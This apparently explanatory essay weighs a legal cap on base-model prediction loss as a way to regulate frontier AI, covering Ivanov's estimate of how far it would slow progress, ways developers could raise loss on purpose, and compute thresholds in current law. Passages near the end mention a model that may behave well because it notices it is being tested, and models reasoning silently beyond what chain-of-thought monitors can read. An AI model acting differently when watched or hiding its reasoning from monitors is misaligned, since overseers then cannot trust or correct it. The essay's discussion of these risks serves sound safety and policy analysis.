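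Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually sets "a lower bound on model capabilities" but not an upper one. A base model that predicts very well should be quite capable even after light post-training. GPT-4.5, for example, had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. But a model with a high loss isn't necessarily weak, because reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability to the same base model.

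The lower bound on ability tends to hold but is not guaranteed, because leaked test text or a specialised training mixture can also lower the loss. Even a reliable lower bound would be of limited use to a regulator, who needs an upper bound to be sure that every permitted model is below a certain level of ability.

The timing of past progress also supports Kaplan. nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the ECI scores of OpenAI's best models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Its models' prediction loss was nearly flat at the time. The rise in Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that reinforcement learning had the same effect there, only later.

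Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the acceleration in AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers also began giving models more computing power to answer each question and having them write out their reasoning, all within a few months. One of its four measures of progress, based on the WeirdML V2 programming tasks, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The base model's loss does not reflect any of these changes in how models are trained and used, regardless of which mattered most.

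### How much a fixed loss would slow progress

If loss misses some of the progress, a limit on it would slow AI down without stopping it. Ivanov tried to estimate by how much. The study used open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text written after all the models' training data, corrected it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted the formula

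ECI = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date of the finished model

The number c is the estimated number of points by which a model should outscore one released a year earlier whose base model had the same loss. It was 6.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The formula fitted well, with an R² of 0.90.

Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, and 6.9 is 52 percent of that. If a limit had held the loss constant for two years, the best score would have risen by about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, which might still be worthwhile.

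The 52 percent estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov says "at most" because a limit would give companies a reason to move researchers and computing power from pretraining to post-training, which could make c larger than it was without one. Ivanov also doesn't know whether the result holds for the leading companies' closed models. The high R² is less impressive than it looks because the models varied widely in size, as they did in Huang and colleagues' comparison of public models.

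The formula also doesn't show what produced the 6.9 points, because c includes everything that changed over those 18 months and is not reflected in the loss. Post-training is the obvious candidate, but developers may also have chosen pretraining text that was more useful for the same loss, as in the experiments that compared educational web pages with general ones, or tuned their models to the benchmarks in the index.

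Half the rise in ECI may not mean half the rise in ability. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. The size of an ECI point depends on the assumptions in Epoch AI's statistical model. The post makes a similar objection to loss, so we cannot say that a fall of 0.01 represents the same progress at 0.90 as at 0.70.

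### Raising the loss on purpose

Developers normally want a low loss. A limit on how low the loss may go would reverse that incentive, because a developer who wanted to keep training would want the loss to look high, which is easy to arrange. A footnote in Ivanov's post gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite if the test text contains a Z, but it could be brilliant at everything else.

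A milder version would be harder to notice. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and a developer makes those tokens a million times less likely. Each one then adds ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, to the total loss, which raises the average by 13.8 ÷ 200 = 0.069 nats per token. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would rise from 0.761 to 0.830, cancelling more than five months of progress at the rate METR calculated. An auditor checking the losses on individual tokens would find this trick quickly, and could probably undo it by training the model briefly on ordinary text before measuring the loss.

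Kaplan is more concerned about ordinary engineering choices than about sabotage. According to 机器之心, his examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding training objectives, and letting the format of the training text diverge from that of the test. A developer might also switch to text diffusion, which does not use the ordinary cross-entropy objective. Any of these could raise the loss without making the model worse after reinforcement learning. The weight-decay experiment described earlier is a small real example, since the base model with slightly higher loss did better after fine-tuning.

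A higher loss also has almost no effect on a developer's sales, because customers never see it. But to lower a model's ECI score, the developer would have to sell a worse product or deliberately misreport its abilities, and auditors have a better chance of catching a false report. This is a good argument for measuring finished models. A developer could still submit a weakened version for testing, but an auditor could compare it with the one that customers or employees use.

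In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities its developer cares about. Manheim replied that most other plausible measures are easier to game, though he agreed that deliberately sabotaging a model's performance on a known data set would be trivial. A limit on loss might therefore work reasonably well if developers want to comply, but it would need inspectors if some do not.

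### Smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning

Even a developer who measured loss honestly could respond to a limit by using a smaller base model and giving it much more reinforcement learning. The developer could also move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not apply. Kaplan thinks the resulting models could be less safe than the ones the limit was meant to prevent.

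Kaplan's evidence comes from four models that went through post-training at the same time. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 with 3.10, Opus 5.5 with 2.79 and Fable 5.2 with 2.67. The models with larger and stronger base models behaved better. He attributes this to stronger base models generalising better from alignment training. Reinforcement learning, however, can amplify any mistake in how the developer set up the rewards. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments and has linked some recent incidents to faulty ones.

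Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to show awareness that it was being tested, which may explain why it behaved well. The comparison covers only four models and doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, which is what a limit on loss would change.

Lower loss also carries a risk, because a model may be able to do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and a chain-of-thought monitor can only read what the model writes. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without written reasoning. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. Kaplan acknowledges all this but argues that better pretraining also produces better monitors, and that limiting only pretraining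 would be more dangerous on balance. The published evidence seems too limited to settle the question.

A limit could also only delay progress. Lorica notes that laboratories could use the time to find better ways to train models. Stein-Perlman makes the same point about any rule that restricts which models companies may create but not their research. The companies' methods would keep improving, and progress could jump when the limit was lifted or when another country stole the methods and the agreement collapsed.

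### Loss compared with computing power

Existing laws use training compute, a cruder measure than loss. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models partly by whether training took more than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world at the time, were trained with fewer operations. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single training run.

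This is possible because training methods have become much more efficient. If a new method lets a developer train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, the model may drop below a legal threshold, but its loss would stay about the same. For this reason, Kaplan considers loss a much better indicator of ability than the computing power used in training. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, also prefers loss because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a lower legal threshold of 10^25 operations, which would cover more models but would go out of date in the same way.

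Computing power has the advantage that a regulator can count operations without choosing a test text or worrying about tokenizers. Operation counts would also help to interpret the losses. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's curve plotted against training operations instead of dates. That chart would show whether the sharp fall in 2026 came from larger training runs or better methods, which is the main uncertainty in gw's explanation.

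Stein-Perlman would prefer a cap on computing power. A cap on all the computing power a company uses would be very different from the thresholds in current law, which apply to single training runs. Kaplan says computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Such a cap would restrict all three, while a limit on loss would restrict none of them directly.

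### What Kaplan would add

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures. One is a score for the finished model, such as the ECI, which would reflect reinforcement learning. Developers can calculate this score only after post-training, so it comes later than the loss, and it has the usual weaknesses of benchmarks. Kaplan would also test directly whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. These tests are more relevant to the danger than loss or the ECI, because a very capable model is less of a threat if its developers can reliably see what it is doing.

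He would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that work people still oversee. Lorica, too, plans to watch AI's share of the work of building new models, and whether monitoring improves. Neither loss nor the ECI measures these things, because companies with equally capable models may give them very different amounts of freedom.

Outsiders cannot check most of these figures, because the strongest models are often not public. Anthropic's best unreleased model in November scored 186.3 on the company's version of the ECI, 6.9 points more than Fable 5.2. Kaplan therefore wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this.

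Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed limiting how companies use new models rather than limiting the models themselves. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research, to give evaluators time to test it. Amodei also announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its model weights from theft.
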